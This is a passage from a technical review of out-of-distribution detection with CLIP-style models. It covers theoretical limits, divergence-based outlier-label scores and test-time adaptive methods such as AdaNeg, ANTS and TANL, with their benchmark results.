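$$P(\text{error}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\alpha + (1 - \text{power})\right]$$

Random guessing has a power equal to α and an error probability of 50%. For any fixed detector, one can choose an outlier distribution whose images all lie in the region that the detector accepts. The power is then zero and the error probability is (1 + α)/2, or 52.5% at a 5% false-alarm rate. (A detector that flags everything has no such region, but it is wrong half the time anyway.)

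As stated, the theorem is only that some outlier distribution makes the detector no better than guessing. The ID distribution itself satisfies this, because "outliers" drawn from p<sub>in</sub> are flagged exactly as often as ID images. The result is more interesting if the outliers differ from the ID images.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a version that requires this difference and covers all thresholds at once. They allow the detector to know p<sub>in</sub> exactly and assume only that different images can share the same score. The proof has three steps:

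1. Take a range of scores that each belong to more than one image.
2. For each of these scores, redistribute the probability among the images that share it. This gives an outlier distribution that differs from p<sub>in</sub>.
3. The share of images at each score stays the same, so at every threshold the detector flags as many outliers as ID images. Its AUROC is 50%.

For example, let ID images follow N(0, 1), and let the outliers have the same distribution of distances from zero but only positive values. A density score gives x and −x the same score, so it detects only 5% of the outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate. The likelihood-ratio test flags only positive values, so it detects 10% of the outliers at the same false-alarm rate and has an AUROC of 75%.

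MCM has the same weakness, because its score stays the same if the similarity to every class name falls by the same amount. If outliers differ from ID images only in being 0.05 less similar to every name, MCM's AUROC on them is 50%. MaxLogit would detect some of these outliers, but it misses other kinds.

Detection is difficult partly because the detector has to judge each image separately. In the example with positive values, ten outliers in a row would be easy to recognise, because ten ID images are all positive only about one time in a thousand. A single positive value is much weaker evidence, because about half of ID images are positive too.

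The failures also occur with real outliers. NegRefine accepts 62% of the NINCO outliers at its 95% threshold. On a dataset containing only those accepted images, its FPR95 would be 100%.

### Learning a detector from examples

The two proofs concern detectors that are already fixed. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) studies whether an algorithm can learn a good detector from training data. It uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory, in which a problem is learnable if some algorithm, given enough examples, comes close to the best achievable performance with high probability.

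"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" (Fang et al., 2022) derives a condition that every learnable OOD detection problem must satisfy, and uses it to prove that learning is impossible in several settings. It also notes that some of the assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice.

The answer also depends on how strictly one defines learning. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, where the same number of training examples is enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the number may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the weaker, non-uniform definition. But a user who doesn't know which case applies can't tell how many examples are enough.

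### How thinly a test can spread its power

A detector that knows only the ID data might still have moderate power against a wide range of outliers, but *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) shows that there is a limit to how wide that range can be. The result applies because such a detector has the same task as a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether data follow a given distribution without specifying an alternative.

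Suppose an ID image consists of many independent coordinates, each following N(0, 1), and outliers have a mean shifted by a distance K in some direction. Janssen's limit follows from the variance of the test. Let φ(x) be 1 if the test flags x and 0 otherwise. Among ID images, φ has variance α(1 − α), and the likelihood ratio r<sub>i</sub> for a shift in direction i has mean 1 and variance e<sup>K²</sup> − 1. The test's power against that shift exceeds α by the covariance of φ and r<sub>i</sub>.

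For shifts at right angles to each other, the ratios are independent. The squared correlations of φ with all of them therefore add up to at most 1, which means that

$$\sum_i \left(\text{power}_i - \alpha\right)^2 \;\le\; \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(e^{K^2} - 1\right)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the number of directions, so every test has a limited total to distribute among them.

With α = 5% and K = 2, the limit is about 2.55. If the user knows which coordinate is higher in the outliers, the best test has a power of 64%. If the shift can be in any one of 512 coordinates, the smallest excess of power over α is at most √(2.55/512), or about 7 percentage points, so any test has a power of at most about 12% for at least one coordinate. A simple test that flags an image if any coordinate is unusually high has a power of about 9%, which is fairly close to this limit.

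Janssen shows that the same limit applies to larger samples if the shifts shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. He advises finding out which alternatives a test detects best and choosing a test that suits the alternatives expected in the experiment. A detector without outlier labels also detects some outliers better than others. MCM, for instance, is best at detecting outliers that match all the class names about equally well.

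The 12% shows how much a correct guess about the outliers can help, even when ID data are perfectly known. It isn't a prediction for CLIP, because image embeddings don't follow independent normal distributions.

### Real outliers are not arbitrary

The no-free-lunch proof relies on outliers chosen after the detector is known. In practice, outliers such as a plant or a piece of furniture in front of a camera appear regardless of which errors the detector makes. If these outliers share certain features, a detector can work well on them and fail only on images it never receives.

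Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argue that researchers must state which family of outlier distributions matters, and that comparing detectors is useful only once that family is standardised. The usual ImageNet-1K benchmark implicitly sets such a family of plants, scenes and textures. Its results therefore support claims about those outliers, and any wider claim needs a reason to think that other outliers behave similarly.

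CLIP's training on text and images taught it many of the distinctions that people make, so an outlier with a common name is likely to differ from the known classes in ways that CLIP represents. This is less likely for fine-grained outliers, where using even their true names as outlier labels leaves many errors.

### Testing for membership in the ID data

Seleznova and colleagues avoid choosing an alternative distribution by asking whether an image lies in the support of the ID distribution, the set of images whose density is above zero. The best detector flags every image outside this set, whatever distribution the outliers follow.

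They point out that the likelihood-ratio test can count the same image as ID against one outlier distribution and as OOD against another, although the classifier gives it the same label either way. They consider this wrong if the purpose is to find out whether the classifier is reliable on that image, so they treat the ID distribution as the distribution of inputs that the classifier can label correctly.

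This definition merges two tasks that Paplhám and colleagues treat separately. A garbage truck in fog that the classifier mislabels is ID by its class but lies outside the set of inputs that the classifier handles correctly. Merging the tasks may help a user who mainly wants to avoid wrong labels, but the definition no longer identifies images of unknown classes, and it changes whenever the classifier does.

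The support is also useful only if outliers lie outside it. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so a support test never flags anything when the ID data come from N(0, 1). Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think image datasets are different, because one wouldn't expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many draws. If so, the true ID density of every house number is zero, and a perfect density model would separate house numbers from CIFAR-10 images without error.

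Zhang and Wischik argue that even a perfect density model could assign higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images, as trained models do. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead blame estimation error. They show that a model can produce good images and fit held-out in-distribution images well but still fail to detect outliers.

They add that if the supports did overlap, no test could be perfect and a wrong density model could outperform the correct one. They find these consequences implausible, but neither is strong evidence against overlap. The best score is a ratio of two densities, so a wrong model can do better if its ID density happens to rank images more like that ratio. Their house-number example is more convincing, at least for categories as different as digits and animals.

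In practice, the support is unknown. A finite set of photographs is consistent with a support that contains only those photographs and with one that contains every possible image. Any method for estimating the support must make an assumption about which unseen images belong to the known classes.

### A certificate that an image is out of distribution

Seleznova and colleagues make this assumption explicit and obtain a guarantee. Let h(x) be the feature vector of image x, and suppose that the feature vectors of ID images fill only part of the feature space. For example, they might all lie in a plane through the origin of a three-dimensional space. If h is continuous at an image whose features lie off the plane, that image is certainly outside the support.

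To see why, let v be the component of h(x) perpendicular to the plane. The product v · h is zero for ID images with probability one. It is positive at x and, by continuity, at images close to x. If x were in the support, those nearby images would have positive probability among ID images, which contradicts v · h being zero with probability one.

The certificate needs no assumption about the outliers, but it can only show that an image is an outlier, not that it is ID. An outlier whose features happen to lie in the plane gets no certificate. If the ID features fill all three dimensions, the method can't certify anything.

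With real data, one has to estimate the subspace. Suppose its true dimension C is known, λ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the matrix E[h(x)h(x)<sup>T</sup>] over ID images, and the estimated matrix differs from the true one by at most ε. Let s(x) be the share of the squared length of h(x) that lies in the estimated subspace. An image is certainly OOD if

$$s(x) < 1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{\lambda - \varepsilon}$$

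With λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 0.78. Once ε reaches a third of λ, the limit is zero and the certificate covers no images. A user who has only in-distribution samples doesn't know the true matrix, so they also need a bound on ε based on the sample size.

Their detector, GradPCA, uses the gradients of the classifier's output with respect to its parameters as features. It works as follows:

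1. Average the gradients of the training images in each known class.
2. Find the main directions in which these class averages differ.
3. For each new image, compute the share of its gradient's length that lies along these directions.
4. Flag the image if that share is too low.

In a well-trained network, images of the same class tend to have similar gradients, so a few directions describe the gradients of most in-distribution (ID) images. GradPCA had the best average result across six tests with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as ID data, and it ranked in the top three in nearly all of them. These results were measured on particular outlier sets, and the certificate doesn't guarantee them because the threshold in ordinary use may not meet its conditions.

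The same tests show that the best type of detector can change with the classifier. Methods that measure distance from typical ID features did best with networks pretrained on a large general dataset. With networks trained only on the ID data, methods that detect low confidence or unusual activations came closer to the best results.

Support-based detection doesn't directly help users who have only class names, because they have no ID images to estimate a subspace from. CLIP may also embed images of two car models so similarly that their features overlap, even if the images themselves never coincide.

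### The worst case over a list of labels

A less ambitious approach keeps the list of outlier labels but doesn't assume that outliers occur in the same proportions as the labels. A dictionary may contain hundreds of flower names and only one word for a steam locomotive, even if most outliers are locomotives. The detector could evaluate the image under other weightings of the same labels.

Outlier-label scores already do this. Let s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>L</sub> be an image's similarities to the L outlier labels, and give the labels weights w<sub>j</sub> that are not negative and add up to 1. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far these weights are from equal weights:

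$$\text{KL}(w \,\|\, u) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} w_j \log (L\,w_j)$$

It is zero if every weight is 1/L and reaches log L if one label has all the weight. For any temperature τ, the following identity holds:

$$\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} e^{s_j/\tau}\right) = \max_{w}\left[\,\sum_{j=1}^{L} w_j s_j \;-\; \tau\,\text{KL}(w \,\|\, u)\right]$$

The left side is a kind of average of the similarities in which high values count more. The right side is the maximum, over all choices of weights, of the weighted mean similarity minus a penalty for moving away from equal weights.

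For the proof, let Z be the sum of e<sup>s<sub>j</sub>/τ</sup> over all L labels, and define the softmax weights w*<sub>j</sub> = e<sup>s<sub>j</sub>/τ</sup>/Z. Then s<sub>j</sub> = τ log w*<sub>j</sub> + τ log Z. Substituting this into the bracket on the right gives

$$\sum_j w_j s_j - \tau\,\text{KL}(w\,\|\,u) = \tau \log\frac{Z}{L} \;-\; \tau \sum_j w_j \log\frac{w_j}{w^*_j}$$

The last sum is the KL divergence between w and w*. It is never negative and is zero only if w = w*, so the maximum is τ log(Z/L), which is the left side of the identity.

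Now write M<sub>out</sub> for this quantity and M<sub>in</sub> for the same quantity over the K known names. Without groups, the known names' share of the softmax is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{L}{K}\, e^{-(M_{\text{in}} - M_{\text{out}})/\tau}}$$

The score therefore ranks images by the difference between M<sub>in</sub> and M<sub>out</sub>. For each image, it uses the weighting of the outlier labels that makes the image look most like an outlier, after the penalty. This helps detect a locomotive even if only one of thousands of outlier labels describes it.

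The temperature τ scales the penalty for unequal weights. Suppose one of 10,000 labels has a similarity of 0.30 to an image and the others have 0.20. At τ = 1, the weights remain almost equal and M<sub>out</sub> is practically 0.20. At τ = 0.01, the single label gets 69% of the weight and M<sub>out</sub> rises to 0.212, which is the weighted mean similarity of 0.269 minus a penalty of 0.057.

That rise is useful if the image is an outlier and harmful if the label overlaps with a known class. Suppose the image is ID and has a similarity of 0.30 to its own class name, while the other known names have negligible weight. If all 10,000 outlier labels have a similarity of 0.20, the image's score is 69%. Raising one of them to 0.30 lowers the score to 41%.

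A higher temperature limits this damage but also removes most of the benefit, as Jiang and colleagues found even with the true outlier names.

### Limiting the weight of a single label

*A Close Look at Negative Label Guided Out-of-distribution Detection* (ICML 2026) develops this worst-case interpretation. It defines an energy for each image based on the margin between the image's similarity to the known names and to the outlier labels. It proves that existing methods estimate the worst-case energy over a set of distributions within a limited KL divergence of the outlier labels. According to the paper, this explains why they tolerate label lists that differ from the real outliers.

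The same analysis finds that existing methods are too pessimistic. They give extreme weight to the labels that fit an image best, so overlapping labels affect them strongly. The paper replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which for an order a above 1 is

$$D_a(w \,\|\, u) = \frac{1}{a-1}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} (L\,w_j)^a\right)$$

As a approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. A higher order penalises large individual weights more. If one maximises the mean similarity subject to a limit on D<sub>a</sub>, the best weights have the form

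$$w_j \;\propto\; \max(s_j - \eta,\, 0)^{1/(a-1)}$$

where the cut-off η depends on the limit and on the similarities. The weights now grow as a power of the similarity instead of exponentially. For a = 2 and a cut-off of 0.10, a label with a similarity of 0.30 has only twice the weight of one with 0.20.

Suppose some of 10,000 labels fit an image equally well and the rest fit it equally badly. For each of the two divergences, the table gives the largest total weight that the fitting labels can receive if the divergence is at most log 2.

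| Labels that fit the image | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1% |
| 100 | 28% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 40% |

The Rényi limit cuts the weight of a single label by a factor of 11 but cuts the weight of a thousand labels by less than a third. One overlapping label can therefore do much less harm, while an outlier that matches many labels still gets a clearly higher outlier similarity.

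The drawback is that an outlier with only one matching label becomes harder to detect, even if that label is its correct name. NegLabel's groups involve the same trade-off. The user can adjust this trade-off by changing the order of the divergence, but choosing the best order requires some idea of how many labels will fit each outlier and how many will overlap with the known classes.

The paper claims state-of-the-art results in various settings. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* makes a similar claim for a different remedy, which subtracts an estimate of the overlap. The Rényi method has the practical advantage of not needing to identify or imitate the overlapping labels. Both claims are about benchmarks with particular outliers, so they don't guarantee performance on unknown ones.

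### Least favourable distributions

Robust statistics uses a stricter worst-case criterion, under which the best test is the one with the highest minimum power over the whole set of alternatives. If the only alternatives are N(3, 1) and N(−3, 1), the best test flags x when |x| > 1.96.

To prove this, mix the two distributions in equal parts. The likelihood ratio of the mixture to N(0, 1) is

$$r(x) = e^{-4.5}\;\frac{e^{3x} + e^{-3x}}{2}$$

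The likelihood ratio of the equal mixture to the inlier distribution rises with distance from zero, so the two-sided test is the most powerful test against the mixture, with a power of 85.1%. Any test's power against the mixture is the average of its powers against the two parts, so no test can have a power above 85.1% against both. The equal mixture is the least favourable distribution, the mixture that is hardest to detect even with the best test for it.

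In 1973, Peter Huber and Volker Strassen extended this approach to cases where the null distribution is uncertain too. Each hypothesis is then a set of distributions, such as all mixtures of an assumed distribution with a small share of any other. They proved that such sets contain a least favourable pair, one distribution from each set, and that the likelihood-ratio test between these two has the best worst-case performance over both sets.

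This guarantee doesn't apply to an outlier-label score. A least favourable distribution is fixed before any image arrives, and it makes outliers as hard to detect as possible. The score uses new weights for each image, set to make that image look as much like an outlier as the penalty allows, so its "worst case" is the worst case for accepting the image.

To find the least favourable mixture of the named categories, one would need the density of images within each category. If CLIP's similarities supplied those densities, as in the proportionality condition for the softmax score, one could search for the weights that give the likelihood-ratio test the highest minimum power across categories. With equal weights, the test maximises only the average power and can miss a whole category.

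### Categories with no label nearby

Reweighting can't add a category to the list. A weighted mean of similarities never exceeds the largest of them, so M<sub>out</sub> is at most the image's similarity to its best-matching outlier label. If an image of a steam locomotive has a similarity of 0.10 to every label on a list of plants, M<sub>out</sub> is 0.10 at any temperature, and the Rényi version gives the same value.

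Categories missing from the original list have zero weight, so giving them any weight makes the KL divergence infinite. A set of distributions with a finite limit on the divergence therefore contains only mixtures of the labels already in the list.

Huber and Strassen's sets can include outliers from categories missing from the list, but only as a limited share of all outliers. If that share is at most 10% and the detector catches 90% of the other outliers, it catches at least 81% of all outliers, even if it misses every outlier from a missing category. Without a limit on that share, the guaranteed detection rate falls to zero.

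Long lists make such gaps less likely, but Zhang, Varma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Matters* that labels chosen for their distance from the known classes may match the real outliers poorly. Zhang and Zhang object in *AdaNeg* to using one fixed list for different kinds of outliers, since its labels may not reflect the images that arrive. Both methods search the test images for the missing information.

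## Revising outlier labels while the detector is in use

A detector in use receives real outlier images, so it can use them to revise its outlier labels instead of relying on a fixed list such as NegLabel's. This is difficult because the outliers are unlabelled and mixed with ID images.

In principle, labels are unnecessary. Let π be the share of outliers in the stream of arriving images. The density of the stream, divided by the density of ID images, is

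$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = 1 - \pi + \pi\, r(x)$$

This rises with the likelihood ratio r(x) whenever π is above zero, so a perfect comparison of the stream with ID images would give the optimal ranking. But rare outliers are hard to learn from. Suppose one in a thousand stream images is an outlier, and some kind of image is ten times as common among outliers as among ID images. That kind is only 0.9% more common in the stream than among ID images.

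AdaNeg, ANTS and TANL have only the class names, with no ID images for such a comparison. They use the detector's own scores to estimate which arriving images are outliers, so errors in those estimates affect the update.

### Storing test images under the labels

AdaNeg, by Zhang and Zhang, starts with NegLabel's 10,000 outlier labels and keeps up to ten image embeddings for each outlier label and each known name. It processes each image as follows:

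1. Compute the known names' share of the softmax from the text labels alone.
2. Treat the image as an outlier if this score is below 0.25 and as ID if it is at least 0.75. Images in between don't enter the store.
3. Store the embedding under the outlier label or known name that fits it best. If all ten places are full, the new image replaces the one with the score closest to 0.5, provided that its own score is more decisive.
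4. For each label, average the text embedding and the stored embeddings, with a weight of e<sup>−5.5(1 − c)</sup> for an embedding whose cosine similarity to the new image is c.
5. Compute the known names' share again with these averages, and add a tenth of it to the first score.

In the published algorithm, step 3 comes before step 4, so a newly stored image matches itself perfectly and its second score mostly repeats the decision from step 2. The stored images are more informative for the uncertain cases in between.

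On the usual four outlier sets, average FPR95 falls from NegLabel's 25.40% to 18.92%. Nearly all of the gain is on SUN, where FPR95 falls from 20.53% to 9.50%, and on Textures, where it falls from 43.56% to 31.27%. The store takes up about 215 MB, and speed drops from 592 to 476 images per second.

### How one mistake leads to others

Consider a simplified detector with one store for ID images and another for outliers. It finds the closest image in each store, with similarities s<sub>in</sub> and s<sub>out</sub>, and computes

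$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(s_{\text{out}} - s_{\text{in}})/0.01}}$$

If S is at least 50%, the detector accepts the image and adds it to the ID store. Otherwise, it adds the image to the outlier store. The ID store contains a clear photograph of a garbage truck. The outlier store is still empty, so the detector uses its labels to classify the next image. That image, a garbage truck in thick fog, fits "submarine" slightly better than "garbage truck", so the detector stores it as an outlier. The next two images also show garbage trucks.

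| New image | Closest stored ID image | Closest stored outlier | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in moderate fog | Clear truck, 0.75 | Truck in thick fog, 0.80 | 0.7% | Reject and store as outlier |
| Truck in light haze | Clear truck, 0.81 | Truck in moderate fog, 0.84 | 4.7% | Reject and store as outlier |

The truck in light haze has a similarity of only 0.74 to the truck in thick fog. If the detector had not stored the second truck as an outlier, the third would have scored 99.9%. So each mistake extends the region that the detector rejects towards ordinary pictures of the class.

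AdaNeg could also store the first truck as an outlier, but the mistake would not spread in this way, because only the original text labels decide what AdaNeg stores. If the second truck clearly fits "garbage truck", AdaNeg stores it with the ID images. The stored images also contribute at most 0.1 to the final score, while the text labels contribute up to 1.

### When outliers are rare

Even when one mistake doesn't lead to another, ID images misjudged as outliers can outnumber the actual outliers in the store. Zhang and Zhang tested this with ImageNet training images as ID and SUN scenes as outliers, and reported the results as FPR95.

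| ID images : outliers | NegLabel | AdaNeg | AdaNeg with adaptive limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 100 | 22.42 | 21.00 | 20.50 |
| 1 : 10 | 21.11 | 12.49 | 12.22 |
| 1 : 1 | 20.99 | 9.81 | 9.73 |
| 10 : 1 | 20.92 | 15.61 | 12.98 |
| 100 : 1 | 21.48 | 20.71 | 15.61 |
| 1,000 : 1 | 23.69 | 26.28 | 18.43 |

The last row has 1.28 million ID images and about 1,280 outliers. If 1% of the ID images scored below 0.25, those images would outnumber the outliers ten to one.

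The adaptive version of AdaNeg estimates the share m of ID images among its 10,000 most recent confident decisions. When m is above one half, it lowers the limit for storing an image as an outlier from 0.25 to 0.5(1 − m). At m = 99%, an image must score below 0.005 to be stored. This keeps AdaNeg ahead of NegLabel even with 1,000 ID images per outlier, but m comes from the detector's own decisions, and many applications may have even fewer outliers.

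A short stream is less of a problem if outliers are common. With five ID images for every four outliers, 900 images were enough to lower FPR95 on SUN from 20.44% to 10.12%.

### Describing the suspected outliers

*ANTS* converts suspected outliers into text with LLaVA-1.5. It builds two lists of outlier labels:

1. Among past test images with a NegLabel score below 0.9, it selects the half with the lowest scores.
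2. LLaVA describes each selected image in about eight words. The prompt tells it not to use the name of the known class that fits the image best. One description is "A boat on water under a cloudy sky."
3. CLIP assigns all past test images to known classes, and ANTS selects the 8% of classes that occur most often. For images assigned to these classes, LLaVA names five things that look like both the image and the class, such as "donut", "muffin" and "croissant".

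The descriptions are meant for far outliers and the look-alike names for near ones. ANTS computes the known names' share separately against each list and combines the two scores:

$$S(x) = \lambda\, S_{\text{desc}}(x) + (1-\lambda)\, S_{\text{look}}(x), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1-a}{(1-a)+(1-b)}$$

Here a and b are the average values of S<sub>desc</sub> and S<sub>look</sub> over the suspected outliers. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the descriptions get two-thirds of the weight because their lower average score marks the suspected outliers more clearly as outliers. Unlike EOE, this method therefore doesn't require the user to say which kind of outlier to expect.

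Average FPR95 on the usual four sets is 11.20%. Most of the benefit depends on selecting the right images and classes. On OpenOOD's far outliers, using only the descriptions gives an FPR95 of 19.22% with the selection in step 1 and 43.87% without it. On near outliers, restricting look-alikes to the frequent classes lowers FPR95 from 74.36% to 63.11%. Without these selections, each list does worse than NegLabel.

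As in AdaNeg, suspected outliers are chosen using NegLabel's fixed score, so the new labels don't affect which images are chosen. But always taking half of the low-scoring images is risky when outliers are rare. If 100 of 1,000 ID images score below 0.9 and one outlier arrives, ANTS selects about 50 images, nearly all of them ID. Leaving out the class name helps only partly, since "a large truck in fog" still describes a garbage truck. The class counts in step 3 also include ID images, so with few outliers they may only reflect which known classes are most common.

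LLaVA takes 73 milliseconds to produce a description and 29 to produce a set of look-alikes, but ANTS rarely calls it. The reported average is 2.84 milliseconds per image, compared with 2.61 for NegLabel, which corresponds to about one description per 400 images. The paper sets the number of labels at 10,000, which would take 12 minutes at one description per call, so the average seems to be based on fewer calls or a very long stream. LLaVA also has to stay in GPU memory.

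### Choosing the dictionary words that images activate

TANL (test-time activated negative labels), which Zhang and colleagues present in *Activation Matters*, keeps the dictionary but changes which words it uses. Let p<sub>w</sub>(x) be the softmax probability of word w for image x among all known names and about 70,000 dictionary words. The average of p<sub>w</sub> over a set of images is the word's activation on that set. TANL works in batches:

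1. Two queues, Q<sub>out</sub> and Q<sub>in</sub>, each hold the last 300 images that the detector confidently judged to be outliers or ID. At the start, images of random noise and the embeddings of known names fill them.
2. Each word's value is the difference between its activations on the two queues:

$$D(w) = \frac{1}{|Q_{\text{out}}|}\sum_{x \in Q_{\text{out}}} p_w(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Q_{\text{in}}|}\sum_{x \in Q_{\text{in}}} p_w(x)$$

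3. The 1,000 words with the highest values become the outlier labels, in that order.
4. TANL scores the batch and adds the confident cases to the queues, where they push out the oldest images.

The current batch also gets a 5% weight in the activations, so an image's score can depend on the other images in its batch. With Textures as outliers, the leading words include "grating" and "polka dot".

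The score gives more influence to words near the top of the ranking. If A(x) is the total weight of the known names and M is the number of outlier labels,

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{A(x)}{A(x) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The first-ranked label appears in all M terms, while the last appears in only one. Suppose A is 1 and one outlier label has a weight of 3, while the others have almost none. The image's score is 25% if that label is ranked first and 99.9% if it is ranked last of 1,000.

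TANL's average FPR95 on the usual four sets is 9.81%. It rises to 12.91% when TANL keeps the new words but uses an ordinary softmax share as the score, so most of the improvement over NegLabel comes from the choice of words. TANL processes 527 images per second. Its two queues need about 1 MB, but it must also keep the embeddings of all 70,000 words available, which take about 143 MB.

TANL has the feedback loop that AdaNeg and ANTS avoid, because its revised score decides which images enter the queues. The damage from a misjudged truck image is limited because it is one of 300 images in its queue, TANL ranks a word lower if it also fits the stored ID images, and newer images eventually replace the truck image.

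Zhang and colleagues also measured what the loop contributes by using only the initial labels to choose what to store. FPR95 rose from 60.06% to 63.00% on near outliers and from 17.21% to 19.04% on far ones. NegLabel's rates are 69.45% and 23.73%, so about 70% of the improvement over NegLabel remains without the loop. A cautious user could give up the rest to prevent mistakes from spreading.

In another test, wrong images were put into TANL's queues during the first batch of 256. TANL fell behind NegLabel only when more than 80% of these images were misjudged. This shows that TANL can recover from a bad start, because later images replace the early ones. The test does not show whether TANL can withstand a steady supply of misjudged ID images.

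### Changing the order and the outliers

A fixed list of outlier labels gives an image the same score no matter when the image arrives. The main TANL experiments shuffle in-distribution (ID) images and outliers together, and the results are worse when one group comes first.

| Order of images | iNaturalist, FPR95 | SUN, FPR95 | Places, FPR95 | Textures, FPR95 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
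| NegLabel, any order | 1.91 | 20.53 | 35.59 | 43.56 | 25.40 |
| TANL, shuffled | 0.42 | 3.53 | 21.90 | 13.38 | 9.81 |
| TANL, all ID images first | 2.97 | 8.35 | 29.63 | 24.91 | 16.47 |
| TANL, all outliers first | 2.74 | 9.06 | 36.00 | 19.14 | 16.73 |

TANL keeps its advantage on average, but on the plants it does worse than NegLabel in both extreme orders. One likely reason is its automatic threshold, which splits the last 20,000 scores into the two most compact groups. It splits the scores even when the stream contains only ID images, and the lower-scoring group can supply false outliers.

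Changing the kind of outlier does much less harm. When the four outlier sets followed one another and the queues were not reset, average FPR95 stayed between 9.99% and 10.68% in all four sequences tested. (The paper prints 11.68% for one sequence, but its four results average 10.68%.) ANTS also remained accurate when near outliers followed far ones or the reverse. Three random shuffles hardly changed AdaNeg's AUROC, but Zhang and Zhang's main experiments start with an empty store for each outlier set, whereas a detector in use gets no notice that the outliers have changed.

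A newer adaptive detector seems less sensitive to image order. *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average FPR95 of 13.28% when all ID images come first.

### Keeping new labels away from the known classes

Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, argue that earlier adaptive methods largely overlook ID images that look like outliers. They turn each suspected outlier, with image embedding v, into a new text embedding t by minimising

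$$1 - \cos(t, v) + \frac{\kappa}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\left(1 + \cos(t, \mu_c)\right)$$

where μ<sub>c</sub> is the average embedding of some training images of class c, and κ is a fixed weight. The first part pulls the new label towards the suspected outlier, and the second pushes it away from the known classes. Like InterNeg, TINS then discards a label if it fits any class average at least as well as that class's own name does. For the truck in thick fog, this would remove a label that had become a better description of garbage trucks than "garbage truck".

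TINS also addresses a side effect of adding outlier labels during use. Each new label increases the denominator of the softmax share and lowers every image's score, so ID images that arrive late score lower than early ones. Yang and colleagues therefore average the weights of the outlier labels within each group instead of summing them.

TINS has an average FPR95 of 6.72% on the usual four sets, compared with 14.04% for InterNeg, which also learns labels from test images. Both methods use labelled ID images, so their results are not directly comparable with those of AdaNeg, ANTS and TANL. TINS also has to optimise a new embedding for every suspected outlier.

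### Are comparisons with fixed lists fair?

The table gives FPR95 for three methods that finish choosing their labels before testing and three that revise them.

| Method | Learns from the test stream | Usual four sets | OpenOOD, near | OpenOOD, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | No | 25.40 | 69.45 | 23.73 |
| LAPT | No | 23.40 | 58.94 | 24.86 |
| CSP | No | 17.51 | – | – |
| AdaNeg | Yes | 18.92 | 67.51 | 17.31 |
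| ANTS | Yes | 11.20 | 60.98 | 15.38 |
| TANL | Yes | 9.81 | 60.06 | 17.21 |

The comparison is fair for a user who expects a long, mixed stream with many similar outliers, since all six methods score the same images without seeing their labels. But it doesn't fairly test how well a method chooses labels in advance, because the adaptive methods have already seen other images from the same outlier set. TANL's main results table lists adaptive and non-adaptive methods separately, while the one in ANTS puts both under "zero shot".

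The benchmark also sets the 95% threshold after the detector has scored the whole stream, but a deployed detector has to classify each image as it arrives. If the labels are fixed, a threshold set on ID images beforehand remains valid as long as the ID images don't change. Revising the labels can change the score of the same image, so the user would have to keep some ID images and rescore them after each update, which the benchmark doesn't account for.

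Much of the advantage of adapting on the usual four sets also depends on ID and OOD images being well mixed in the test stream. When all the ID images come first, TANL's FPR95 is 16.47%, only about one point better than the 17.51% that CSP reaches with a fixed list. On near outliers, none of the three adaptive methods has a lower FPR95 than LAPT, which doesn't use the test stream. TANL does have a higher AUROC than LAPT there (84.53% compared with 82.63%).
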